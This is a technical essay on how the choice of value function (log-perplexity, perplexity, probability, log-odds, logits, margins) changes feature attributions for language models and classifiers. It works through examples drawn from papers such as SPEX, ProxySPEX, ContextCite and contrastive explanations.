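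The factor 1/T² doesn't affect which weights are best. The expression in brackets is the original problem with a penalty of λT, so a fixed penalty has the same effect on log-perplexity as a penalty T times larger has on the original problem.

In the example with the document and the instruction, suppose the two effects add in log-probability and the analyst fits the surrogate to all four possible masks. A LASSO penalty then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.1, and sets weights smaller than that to exactly zero. For the 200-token output, the log-probability weights of 4.61 and 10.26 become 4.51 and 10.16. The log-perplexity weights of 0.023 and 0.051 both become zero, so the explanation assigns no importance to either the document or the instruction.

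Cross-validation removes the difference by choosing the penalty whose model best predicts the values of masks left out of the fit. For log-perplexity, it selects a penalty T times smaller, which gives the same explanation, provided the candidate penalties scale with the data. A short list of fixed candidates may not contain the right penalty. A ridge penalty, which uses squared weights, avoids this problem because the penalty term and the error both shrink by a factor of T².

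### What counts as a token

T depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. If another model split the answer in the running example into four tokens and gave it the same probability under every mask, its log-perplexity attributions would be half as large, at 0.13, 0.53 and 1.05, even though the sentences had the same influence. This can distort comparisons between models with different vocabularies, or between a language that a tokenizer handles well and one that it breaks into small fragments. Dividing by the number of characters instead of T gives a scale that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

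For very short answers, counting the end-of-sequence token can noticeably change the attributions. In the example, it raises T from 2 to 3. If the model is certain to stop after the answer under every mask, the sum stays the same and all three attributions fall by a third.

The token count may come from a different model than the one that wrote the output. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), a method for closed models, scores a closed model's fixed output with a smaller open one. Any per-token average then depends on the smaller model's tokenizer and probabilities.

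### Perplexity gives different attributions

Replacing log-perplexity with its exponential, perplexity, changes the attributions. With negative perplexity as the value function, the Shapley values in the running example are 0.36 for A, 13.7 for B and 16.5 for C. A's share falls from 7% to 1%, B's rises from 31% to 45%, and C's falls from 62% to 54%.

The exponential magnifies changes that happen while the answer is improbable. When B joins an empty context, perplexity drops from 31.6 to 4.5, a gain of 27. When A joins C, it drops from 2.2 to 1.1, a gain of only 1.1, although this is the step that makes the answer likely. In log-perplexity the two gains are 1.96 and 0.69. The logarithm already favoured B over A in this way, and perplexity favours B much more. If the answer's probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, both with no sentences and with A alone, B's score would rise to 47.9 and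 C's to 50.7, while A's would stay at 0.36.

Leave-one-out still ranks the sentences C, A, B, with scores of 3.42, 0.53 and 0.06. It gives the same ranking for any increasing function of the probability.

With perplexity, the shares depend on the output length T. A's share would be 0.1% if the answer were a single token with the same probabilities, and about 7% if the same total log-probabilities were spread over 200 tokens. The second figure is almost the same as for log-perplexity because the exponential of x is roughly 1 + x when x is close to zero, so perplexity is roughly log-perplexity plus 1 when log-perplexity is small under every mask. The two differ most for short answers that become very unlikely without the right evidence.

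The choice between perplexity and log-perplexity also affects what counts as an interaction between features. Suppose an answer has a perplexity of 12 without two documents, 4 with only the first, 6 with only the second, and 2 with both. The first document divides the perplexity by three whether or not the second is present, and the second halves it whether or not the first is present, so their effects on log-perplexity add. But the first document lowers perplexity by 8 on its own and by only 4 when the second is present. A method that detects interactions would therefore find one using perplexity and none using log-perplexity.

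### One quantity under several names

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) introduced MExGen, a framework for attributing generated text to parts of a long input. The paper compares several "scalarizers", functions that turn an output into a number. One of them, "Log Prob", averages the log-probabilities of the output tokens, so it equals the negative log-perplexity.

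Monteiro Paes and colleagues say Captum's default corresponds to this scalarizer, although Captum adds up the token log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens. The two give the same rankings and shares, but they differ in the size of the scores and in the results of a LASSO with a fixed penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also treat the sum of SHAP's scores over output tokens as equivalent, assuming that SHAP explains log-probabilities. SHAP's rescoring wrapper uses log-odds, so that equivalence is only approximate.

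*RoPE-LIME* uses the negative log-likelihood, which can mean either the negative sum or the negative average of the token log-probabilities. Either way, features that support the output get negative scores.

The papers on SPEX and ProxySPEX, the two methods for finding interactions between features, use several of these names. In the main text of the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues explain the negative log-perplexity of the original output. They cite MExGen and ContextCite for the practice, though ContextCite uses log-odds. In the appendix, they write "log-perplexity" without the minus sign. In the ProxySPEX paper, Butler and colleagues write "perplexity" in the main text and "log-perplexity" in the appendix.

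| Source | Name | Quantity | When the output becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Log-probability | Sum over tokens | Rises |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Log Prob | Average over tokens | Rises |
| Kang and colleagues, main text | Negative log-perplexity | Average over tokens | Rises |
| Kang and colleagues, appendix | Log-perplexity | Negative average | Falls |
| Butler and colleagues, main text | Perplexity | Exponential of the negative average | Falls |
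| Butler and colleagues, appendix | Log-perplexity | Negative average | Falls |

The discrepancy in ProxySPEX matters more than the one in SPEX, which is harmless apart from the sign. ProxySPEX also gives different models in its main text and its appendix. The main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the SPEX experiments, in nearly the same words as the SPEX appendix. The appendix may have carried over the SPEX description, in which case it is weak evidence that the ProxySPEX experiments used the logarithm.

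The group's software, basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer* (2024), doesn't resolve this, because users write their own value function, which takes a table of masks and returns one number for each. Later publications also leave the choice open. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) summarises both methods and refers only to a shift in the model's predictions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley values depend only on the differences between v(S) and the value for the complementary mask, which keeps exactly the features that S removes. That is true of any value function, so it gives no reason to prefer one, and none of the eight benchmarks in the paper's main comparison involves generated text. Anyone reproducing the ProxySPEX results should take the value function from the experiment scripts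 rather than from the prose.

### The text-generation experiments in SPEX and ProxySPEX

Both papers use the same two question-answering datasets for generated text, HotpotQA and DROP. Both also use classification data, and ProxySPEX uses image-captioning data as well. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are the sentences of those articles. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the features are its words. The analyst replaces masked features with a placeholder for an unknown word.

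Kang and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset, with contexts of 8 to 127 sentences for HotpotQA and 8 to 1,024 words for DROP. Butler and colleagues used 50 questions from each and only long contexts, of 64 to 128 sentences for HotpotQA and 256 to 512 words for DROP. Their largest budget comes to about 5,300 masks for a context of 100 sentences. On one HotpotQA context of 128 sentences, SPEX identified the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary and ranked them as the most important three-way interaction.

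The prompts in both papers end with "Keep your answers as short as possible," which limits the differences in length between outputs, so dividing by T matters little. The main measure of success is faithfulness, defined as R², the share of the variation in v over random masks that the surrogate predicts. Dividing both v and the surrogate by T leaves R² unchanged. It doesn't put the LASSO baselines at a disadvantage either, because both papers chose the penalty by five-fold cross-validation.

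Whether ProxySPEX used perplexity or its logarithm matters more for short answers, where the two differ most. In the running example, the best linear surrogate over all eight masks explains 87% of the variation in log-perplexity but only 72% in perplexity. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is about 15–25% more faithful than methods that score features one at a time. If they used perplexity, some of that advantage on HotpotQA and DROP could come from interactions that the exponential created.

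The papers' second measure is even more sensitive. It removes the features that a method ranks as most influential and divides the change in v by the size of v for the complete input. T and the sign cancel again. But log-perplexity is close to zero when the answer's probability is close to 1, and dividing by it produces very large scores. In the running example, removing C gives a score of 27 with log-perplexity and 3.2 with perplexity. If the answer's probability with the full context were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the log-perplexity score would be 297, so an average over many questions mostly reflects the answers to which the model assigned the highest probability.

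## Probability and log-odds of the same output

Log-probability hardly changes once an answer is likely. If removing a sentence lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the log-probability falls by only 0.10, although the model is now ten times as likely to write something else. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), fall by 2.40, because the odds drop from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11. The log-odds equal the log-probability of the original output minus that of everything else the model might write, so they are a kind of logit difference.

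An analyst can also explain the probability p itself, which Captum offers as the alternative to its default. All three value functions come from the same rescoring, but they give different weight to the same change:

| Change in p | Gain in p | Gain in log p | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
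| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 2.31 |

The slope of log p is 1/p, which is steep only near 0. The slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is steep near both 0 and 1. The slope of p is 1 everywhere, so compared with the log-odds, p gives more weight to changes near 0.5. For example, a sentence that triples the odds of an answer always adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but it raises p by 0.002 if p was 0.001, by 0.25 if it was 0.5, and by 0.007 if it was 0.99.

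### Three sets of scores for A, B and C

In the invented example, the log-odds of the answer are −6.91 with no sentences or with A alone, −2.94 with B or with A and B, and −1.39 with C. They are −0.41 with B and C, 1.39 with A and C, and 2.20 with all three. The Shapley values are:

| Sentence | p | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.09 | 2.11 | 2.41 |
| C | 0.54 | 4.19 | 5.36 |

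A scores higher than B under p but lower under log p. The scores for p are in percentage points. When the sentences are added in a random order, A raises the probability that the model gives this answer by 27 points on average, and B raises it by 9. The scores for log p are factors that multiply this probability, and B's factor is larger than A's. The log-odds scores are factors that multiply the odds of this answer against all others, by 3.8 for A, 11 for B and about 210 for C.

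Log-odds give A more credit than log p does, because A's useful steps end at a high probability. The step from 0.2 to 0.8 counts 2.77 in log-odds and 1.39 in log p. B's main step, from 0.001 to 0.05, counts about 3.9 on both scales. A would get more credit than B in log-odds if the answer's probability with A alone were above about 0.009, compared with 0.025 in log p.

The ranking by p is the useful one for an analyst deciding which sentences to keep so that the model still gives the answer. It's a bad choice for studying a rare but harmful output. A sentence that raises the probability of such an output from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 0.001 in p, less than the 0.01 scored by a sentence that moves a harmless answer from 0.50 to 0.51. The sentence that affects the harmful output scores 6.9 in both log p and log-odds.

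### Interactions that depend on the scale

Two features can interact on one scale and not on another, as with perplexity and its logarithm. The interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

Suppose an answer has probability 0.05 with neither of two sentences. The first sentence multiplies the probability by 8 and the second by 2, whether or not the other is present, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and, with both, 0.8. In log p the gains of 2.08 and 0.69 simply add up, and I is zero. In p the sentences add 0.35 and 0.05 separately but 0.75 together, so nearly half of the joint effect is interaction. Each of the three scales can make an interaction vanish:

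| Neither, first, second, both | I in p | I in log p | I in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.988 | −0.31 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.41 |

In the second row, each sentence multiplies the odds by 9. An analyst using p or log p would call the two sentences partly redundant, but only because a probability can't rise above 1.

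A change of scale can also reverse the sign of an interaction. In the running example, without A, B adds 0.049 to the probability on its own and 0.2 when C is present, so B and C reinforce each other in p (I = 0.15). In log p, B adds 3.91 on its own and 0.69 when C is present, so they look redundant (I = −3.22).

However, no change of scale removes the interaction between A and C. A has no effect on its own but raises the probability when C is present, and the same is true for every increasing function of p. The interaction between two copies of the same fact also remains on every scale, because either copy is enough and the second adds nothing. An analyst who finds an interaction can therefore check whether it remains on the other scales before concluding that it reflects how the model combines the sentences.

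### Fitting log-odds with a linear surrogate

*ContextCite* fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds of a response, or of one statement in it, in five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a mask that keeps each source with probability one half, and delete the others from the context.
3. Rescore the original response under the mask to find its probability p.
4. Convert p to log-odds.
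5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of masks, fit a LASSO model that predicts the log-odds from the masks, and use its weights as attributions.

One example in the paper explains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answer about the weather in Antarctica. The context has 98 sentences, but the algorithm uses only 32 masks. The number of masks that a sparse fit needs grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Two sentences account for most of the answer, and the masks fall into four clusters according to which of the two are present. Removing both sentences lowers the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so a linear model fits well.

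The paper uses log-odds because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while a linear model can predict any number. Log-odds can also take any value, which makes them a more natural target for regression. In the running example, a least-squares surrogate fitted to p over all eight masks predicts a probability of −0.16 when no sentences are present. A surrogate for log p can also make impossible predictions, because log p has an upper limit of zero and a linear model doesn't. Its prediction for all three sentences corresponds to a probability of 1.90. The surrogate for log-odds predicts 0.0011 with no sentences and 0.91 with all three, close to the true values of 0.001 and 0.9. But it predicts 0.48 for A and C together, where the true value is 0.8, because a linear model has no term for their interaction.

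*ContextCite* acknowledges that a linear surrogate may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggests testing it on a few masks left out of the fit. Log-odds also magnify differences between very small probabilities. One in a million and one in a billion are about as far apart in log-odds as 0.03 and 0.97. Each mask removes about half the context, so many masks may leave the answer very improbable, and the surrogate is then fit to differences that no reader of the model's answers would notice.

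The weights can correspond to very large changes in odds. In one example with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the top source for an answer about the musician Steven Wilson has a weight of 7.96, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. The top source for a sentence in a news summary has a weight of 26.3, which multiplies them by about 260 billion.

The scale also affects which sources LASSO drops. ContextCite always sets scikit-learn's LASSO penalty to 0.01. With enough independent masks, this moves each weight about 0.04 towards zero, so a source has to change the odds by about 4% to get a nonzero weight. If LASSO were fitted to p instead, the same penalty would drop every source that changes p by less than four percentage points.

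### Long outputs and short statements

The log-odds and the log-probability are almost the same when p is small, as it usually is for a long output. If every token has probability 0.95, the values are:

| Output tokens | p | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 2.23 |
| 20 | 0.36 | −1.03 | −0.58 |
| 100 | 0.006 | −5.13 | −5.12 |

For the 100-token output, the two functions give nearly identical attributions as long as no mask makes the output much more likely. The choice between them matters mainly for short, confident statements, such as a name, a date or a "yes". It can also matter for long passages that the model copies word for word, because these can have a high probability. If each of 200 copied tokens has probability 0.9999, the whole passage has probability 0.98.

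Probability works badly for long outputs. Suppose removing one sentence lowers the probability of every token in the 100-token output from 0.95 to 0.90, and removing another lowers it to 0.85. Their leave-one-out scores in log p are 5.4 and 11.1. In p they are 0.00589 and 0.00592, because either removal eliminates nearly all of the output's already small probability. An analyst using p could tell that both sentences matter, but would have trouble seeing that one matters much more.

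Length doesn't have this effect on SHAP's attributions, because SHAP takes the log-odds of each output token separately. If the probability of one token in a 100-token summary falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and the others stay the same, the log-odds of the whole summary fall by about 0.10, but the sum of the token log-odds falls by 2.40. The sum can therefore give a lot of weight to small changes in the probability of punctuation, word endings and other tokens that the model was almost certain to write.

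### Learning attributions from log-odds

ContextCite has to run the model on a new set of masks for every response. Its successor, Attribution with Attention (AT2), which two of the same researchers introduced with a new colleague in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does this work once for each model and keeps log-odds as the target. AT2 uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the network, called an attention head, draws on each earlier token. A source's score is a weighted sum over all the heads:

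$$a_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, w_{h,i}$$

Here w_{h,i} is the attention that head h gives to source i while the model writes the output, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers rescored the outputs of 2,000 training examples under 32 random masks each, for 64,000 runs in all. For each mask, they summed the scores of the remaining sources to get a prediction. They trained the coefficients to maximise the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the log-odds of the output.

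Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, so the choice of scale still affects training. But doubling every coefficient leaves the correlation unchanged, so, unlike a ContextCite weight of 2, an AT2 score of 2 doesn't mean that a source adds 2 to the log-odds. AT2 scores can rank the sources of one output, but they don't give the size of an effect.

The researchers tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions and the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's algorithm when that used many masks. On the test they timed, AT2, once trained, took less than half as long as a single run of the model, while ContextCite's algorithm needed at least 32 runs to perform similarly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset did about as well as those learned from the task itself.

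### Counting answers as votes

So far the analyst has known which output to explain. But when the input is masked, the model may write answers that nobody listed in advance, and an analyst may want to know which documents lead to which answer. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) switches from log-probability to probability for this purpose.

In principle, v(S) could be a list with one entry for every text the model might write, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute the whole list. An analyst can generate only a few likely texts. Setting the probabilities of all the others to zero introduces little error, but their logarithms would be unknown large negative numbers, or minus infinity if the probabilities were set to zero.

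Enouen and colleagues take their formula from the Shapley-Shubik power index, which measures how much influence each voter has on the result of a vote. Each feature is a voter, and the model's answers are the candidates:

$$\phi_i(y) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\max\big(0,\; p(y \mid S \cup \{i\}) - p(y \mid S)\big)\big]$$

Enouen and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, so each mask yields exactly one answer. They give that answer probability 1 and every other text probability 0. The algorithm adds documents one at a time in a random order and generates an answer after each addition. S is the set of documents added before document i. If adding i changes the answer, i gets one vote for the new answer. After many random orders, each document has a tally of votes for every answer that came up.

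Suppose the model in the running example writes the original answer only when its probability is above one half, which happens when the model has both A and C, with or without B. In three of the six orders, C is added after A and gets the vote, and in the other three A is added after C and gets it. A and C therefore each get half the votes for this answer, and B gets none. B may still get votes for other answers, for example if the model gives a different answer when it has only B.

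Votes don't reflect how much a document changes an answer's probability. A document that raises it from 0.05 to 0.45 may get no vote, while another that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 gets a full vote. The method also treats two wordings of the same answer as different candidates, so it suits short answers better than paragraphs. The formula doesn't count decreases, so a document loses no votes for making the model drop an answer, and an answer that the model drops and later returns to can receive more than one vote per order. The published pseudo-code starts with an empty text as the current answer, so the first document in each order gets a vote even if the model would have written the same answer without any documents.

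Enouen and colleagues used the votes to re-rank retrieved passages for question answering. They scored each ranking by the area under the recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top. On the Natural Questions dataset, the score rose from 84.2 to 88.5, about the same as the 88.4 from attention weights. On MIRACL, it fell from 80.2 to 77.3 with the original labels, which cover only ten passages per question, but rose from 84.5 to 86.4 when they added model-generated labels. These comparisons show that votes can help with retrieval, but they don't include log-probability.

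Probability is also easier to estimate when only the model's text is available. If the model samples its answers, the share of runs that produce a given answer is an unbiased estimate of p. If an answer appears in none of 20 runs, its estimated probability is zero, which is usable, but its estimated log-probability and log-odds are both minus infinity.

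## Logits and logit differences

An attribution method can also explain a logit, one of the raw scores that a network computes before the softmax. Log-probability and log-odds both follow from these scores. If a classifier gives class c the logit z_c and the probability p_c, the logarithm of the softmax formula is

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The last term is the log-sum-exp of all the logits. The combined probability of the other classes, 1 − p_c, has the same softmax denominator as p_c, so the denominator cancels in the odds:

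$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

It also cancels in the ratio of any two probabilities, which makes the difference between two logits a log-ratio:

$$z_c - z_k = \log\frac{p_c}{p_k}$$

With only two classes, the sum over the other classes has one term, and the logit difference equals the log-odds.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives the complete input the logits (5, 3, 1), and the analyst wants to explain class one. The table shows what three masks might do.

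| Logits | p of class one | Raw logit | log p | Log-odds | Difference with class two | Difference with class three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1), complete input | 0.87 | 5 | −0.14 | 1.87 | 2 | 4 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 4 | −0.14 | 1.87 | 2 | 4 |
| (5, 4.5, 1) | 0.62 | 5 | −0.49 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 4 |
| (5, 3, 4.5) | 0.57 | 5 | −0.55 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.5 |

The mask that gives (4, 2, 0) lowers the raw logit by 1 without changing any probability. An analyst who explains the raw logit would credit the removed feature with a contribution of 1, although removing it doesn't change the classifier's prediction. The mask that gives (5, 4.5, 1) leaves the raw logit at 5 but raises the logit of class two, so the difference between classes one and two falls by 1.5 and log p falls by 0.34. With (5, 3, 4.5), log p falls by 0.41 because the logit of class three has risen, but the difference between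 classes one and two doesn't change.

For small changes, the gradient shows how these quantities fit together:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_k p_k \, \nabla (z_c - z_k)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logit differences, where each difference is weighted by the rival class's probability. For the complete input, the weights are 0.12 for class two and 0.02 for class three. The gradient of the log-odds is the same sum with the weights rescaled to add up to 1, which gives 0.88 and 0.12. Explaining either quantity therefore compares the class mainly with its most probable rivals, whereas a logit difference lets the analyst choose the rival.

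### Changing logits without changing predictions

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. The number can differ for each input, which causes problems for attribution.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same arbitrary function g(x) of the input to every logit of a network leaves its predictions, losses and loss gradients unchanged. But the gradient of each logit then includes the gradient of g, which can have any pattern. The paper concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

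The same argument applies to methods that remove features. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are linear in v, so the attributions for z_c + g are those for z_c plus those for g. Suppose g is 10 when the word "the" is present in a prompt and 0 when it is masked. The attribution for "the" then increases by 10 for every class, although adding g never changes any probability.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image support a class by drawing a heatmap over it. The attack computes a term from the units in one corner of the network's final pooling layer and adds it to every logit. This can radically change the heatmap without changing the classifier's output probabilities.

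Such an attack requires access to the network's weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have misleading logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility of the problem arising without an attacker, because separate training runs may produce models that behave the same way near an input but have very different logits.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask the reverse question: if logit gradients can be arbitrary, why do they usually highlight sensible parts of an image? Their hypothesis is that a classifier contains an implicit model of what its inputs look like:

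$$p(x, y = i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this reading, with equally common classes, the gradient of z_i shows how to make the image more typical of class i, which is different from making class i more probable given the image. Blue sky might be typical of photographs of both birds and aeroplanes, and so raise both logits without helping the classifier distinguish them.

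To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained image classifiers with an added objective that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. This made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, while pushing the implicit model away from that distribution made them less so. In their main setting, the CIFAR-100 dataset of small photographs, the added objective reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. These experiments suggest that raw-logit gradients carry information in ordinary image classifiers, but that some of it concerns what a class looks like rather than why the classifier chose it.

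The same problem affects tests of attributions. A common test deletes the pixels that a method ranks as least relevant and checks that the output barely changes. If the output is a logit, a method scores better when its deletions keep the image typical under the implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or in classification accuracy instead.

### The case for a raw logit

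The main advantage of a logit is that it can be written as a sum. In most networks the last layer is linear, so each logit is a sum of contributions from the parts of the final hidden vector. The softmax then combines it with every other logit. Jumelet (2020) uses this additivity to examine grammatical errors with *diagNNose*, a software library for analysing language models. He gives the language model DistilRoBERTa the sentence "The athletes above Barbara" followed by a blank, and examines the logits for "approve" and "approves". Each logit equals the sum of one contribution per input word and a term for the model's built-in biases.

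DistilRoBERTa wrongly prefers "approves". On sentences of this type, with a plural subject and a singular name before the verb, it picks the correct form only 32.4% of the time. Jumelet attributes this error to "athletes", whose contribution is too small to outweigh the negative contributions of the other words. Since he decomposes both logits, subtracting one set of contributions from the other, word by word, gives a decomposition of the logit difference. Neither logit alone would explain why the model preferred one form over the other.

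Raw logits seem to separate evidence for a class from evidence against its rivals, but the model's predictions can't determine which kind of evidence a feature provides. In the three-class example, the mask that gives (5, 4.5, 1) leaves the logit of class one unchanged and raises that of class two by 1.5, which suggests that the missing feature was evidence against class two. But the logits (3.5, 3, −0.5) give exactly the same probabilities, and under them the mask lowers class one by 1.5 and leaves class two unchanged, which suggests that the feature was evidence for class one.

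To score one class without choosing another to compare it with, an analyst can subtract the mean of all the logits from that class's logit. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this score, which is the average difference between the class's logit and all the logits, including its own. For the four rows of the table, the score is 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.83. This works less well for a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, because the model has almost no chance of generating nearly all the tokens in the average.

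Researchers still use raw logits to explain generated text. Nguyen, for instance, explains each token's logit when measuring how much of the attribution goes to the generated prefix. If every logit in the vocabulary rose by 8 between the baseline and the real prompt, 8 points of the total attribution would come from a change that has no effect on what the model writes. Nguyen's general definitions for text models use the log-probability instead, so his percentages are based on a slightly different quantity from the one he defines.

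### Classification tasks in SPEX and ProxySPEX

The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers use four value functions for tasks where the model chooses between classes or options. For sentiment analysis, both explain the raw logit of the positive class in a small classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. SPEX uses 160 reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, and ProxySPEX uses 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds an interaction between "never" and "fails", a double negative that methods without interactions must split into separate scores for each word.

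Explaining one raw logit is probably harmless here because there are only two classes. The usual cross-entropy loss has equal and opposite gradients for the two logits, so each training step changes the last layer's two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum therefore keeps its small random starting value, apart from any weight decay, and the two logits should stay close to opposites, such as 3 and −3. The positive class's logit is then about half the log-odds and gives the same rankings. An analyst can check this by recording both logits under every mask.

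Butler and colleagues describe the logit of the predicted class as a common choice for classification, but their sentiment experiment uses the positive class for every review. So when the classifier labels a review negative, the words that support that label get negative scores.

Kang and colleagues also explain a one-word answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and the only effect of pulling the lever may be physical strain. The model has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is "True", but the model answers "False" 92.1% of the time.

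Kang and colleagues describe the value function as the logit for "true" in the main text, but as the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" in the appendix. The appendix version equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels. It can also be computed for a closed model whose interface gives log-probabilities but not logits. If "True" accounts for the remaining 7.9% of answers, the value for the complete prompt is log(0.079/0.921), or about −2.46.

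Shapley values for this quantity show that the two occurrences of "trolley" contribute most to the wrong answer. SPEX finds a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. "False" is a natural foil, or alternative to compare the answer with, because the instructions allow only two answers. If masking the prompt made the model start writing something else, the comparison would miss the change as long as the ratio of the probabilities of "True" and "False" stayed the same.

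### A foil that changes between masks

In one case study, Butler and colleagues use the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set as features and ask which of them are responsible for a classifier's prediction on a test image. A mask is a choice of which images to train on, so computing v(S) means training a new model on S. They use the results of 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained, each on half of the images, and examine 60 test images.

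The value function is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$v(S) = z_c - \max_{k \neq c} z_k$$

A positive margin means the model classifies the test image correctly. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the margin, and the analyst doesn't have to name a foil in advance. But the foil can change from one mask to another. In the three-class example, the margin is 0.5 for both (5, 4.5, 1) and (5, 3, 4.5), but the runner-up is class two for the first mask and class three for the second.

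This switching can create interactions. Suppose a test image shows a bird, and without two groups of training images the logits are 5 for bird, 3 for cat and 3 for dog. One group contains cats and raises the cat logit by 1, and the other contains dogs and raises the dog logit by 1. Either group alone reduces the margin from 2 to 1, and so do both together. The groups look redundant even though neither changes the other's effect on the logits. If the analyst always compares bird with cat, the cat group has an effect of −1, the dog group has an effect of 0, and there is no interaction.

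Log-odds change more smoothly than the margin when a different class becomes the strongest competitor, because they include all the other classes instead of only the strongest. With these three classes, each group alone lowers the log-odds by 0.62, and the two together lower them by 1.00. The margin is never smaller than the log-odds and exceeds them by at most the logarithm of the number of other classes, which is 2.20 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

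Butler and colleagues find that many redundant pairs are training images that closely resemble the test image, as one would expect from real duplication. Still, some interactions between images of different classes could arise because the runner-up class changes. Refitting the surrogate to the logit difference against one fixed rival class would show how many do.

Butler and colleagues' other case study uses accuracy instead of logits. They treat the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as features, switch some off, and define v(S) as the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin. If switching off a head shrinks every margin but leaves them all above zero, the head gets no credit. The smallest possible change in v is 1/120. Accuracy suits their purpose, which is to remove as many heads as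 possible while keeping the right answers, but an average logit difference would give more information about each head's contribution.

### Why this word instead of another

A language model choosing the next token is also a classifier, so the analyst can explain why it chose one token rather than another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". A gradient method applied to "barking" alone usually highlights the word just before it. "From" is important because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. The word that most favours "barking" over "crying" is "dog", while the word that most favours it over "walking" is "stop".

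Yin and Neubig adapted three methods. The simplest is erasure, which is leave-one-out with a word's vector set to zero. If q is the model's output for a token, y_t is the target, y_f is the foil and x_{¬i} is the input without word i, the contrastive score is

$$S^*_i = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

This is word i's score for the target minus its score for the foil. The result is the same whether q is a logit or a log-probability, because the two differ by a term that cancels. The same holds for gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. The third method, gradient norm, sums the absolute values of the gradient of the difference. It shows how strongly a word affects the choice between the two tokens, but not in which direction.

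To test whether the explanations point to the right evidence, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences from the BLiMP dataset that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar dictates which earlier word should determine the choice, here "Katherine". For each method, they ranked the input words by score and averaged the reciprocal of the first correct word's rank, so a perfect method would score 1.

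They conclude that contrastive explanations match the known evidence better overall, but their detailed results vary widely between methods. The table shows how many of the 11 grammatical patterns with detailed results had a better score for the contrastive version.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 7 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Gradient × input | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Erasure | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

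The evidence is strong for erasure, the only one of the three methods that removes words. For gradient × input on GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model, the foil worsened the explanations more often than it improved them.

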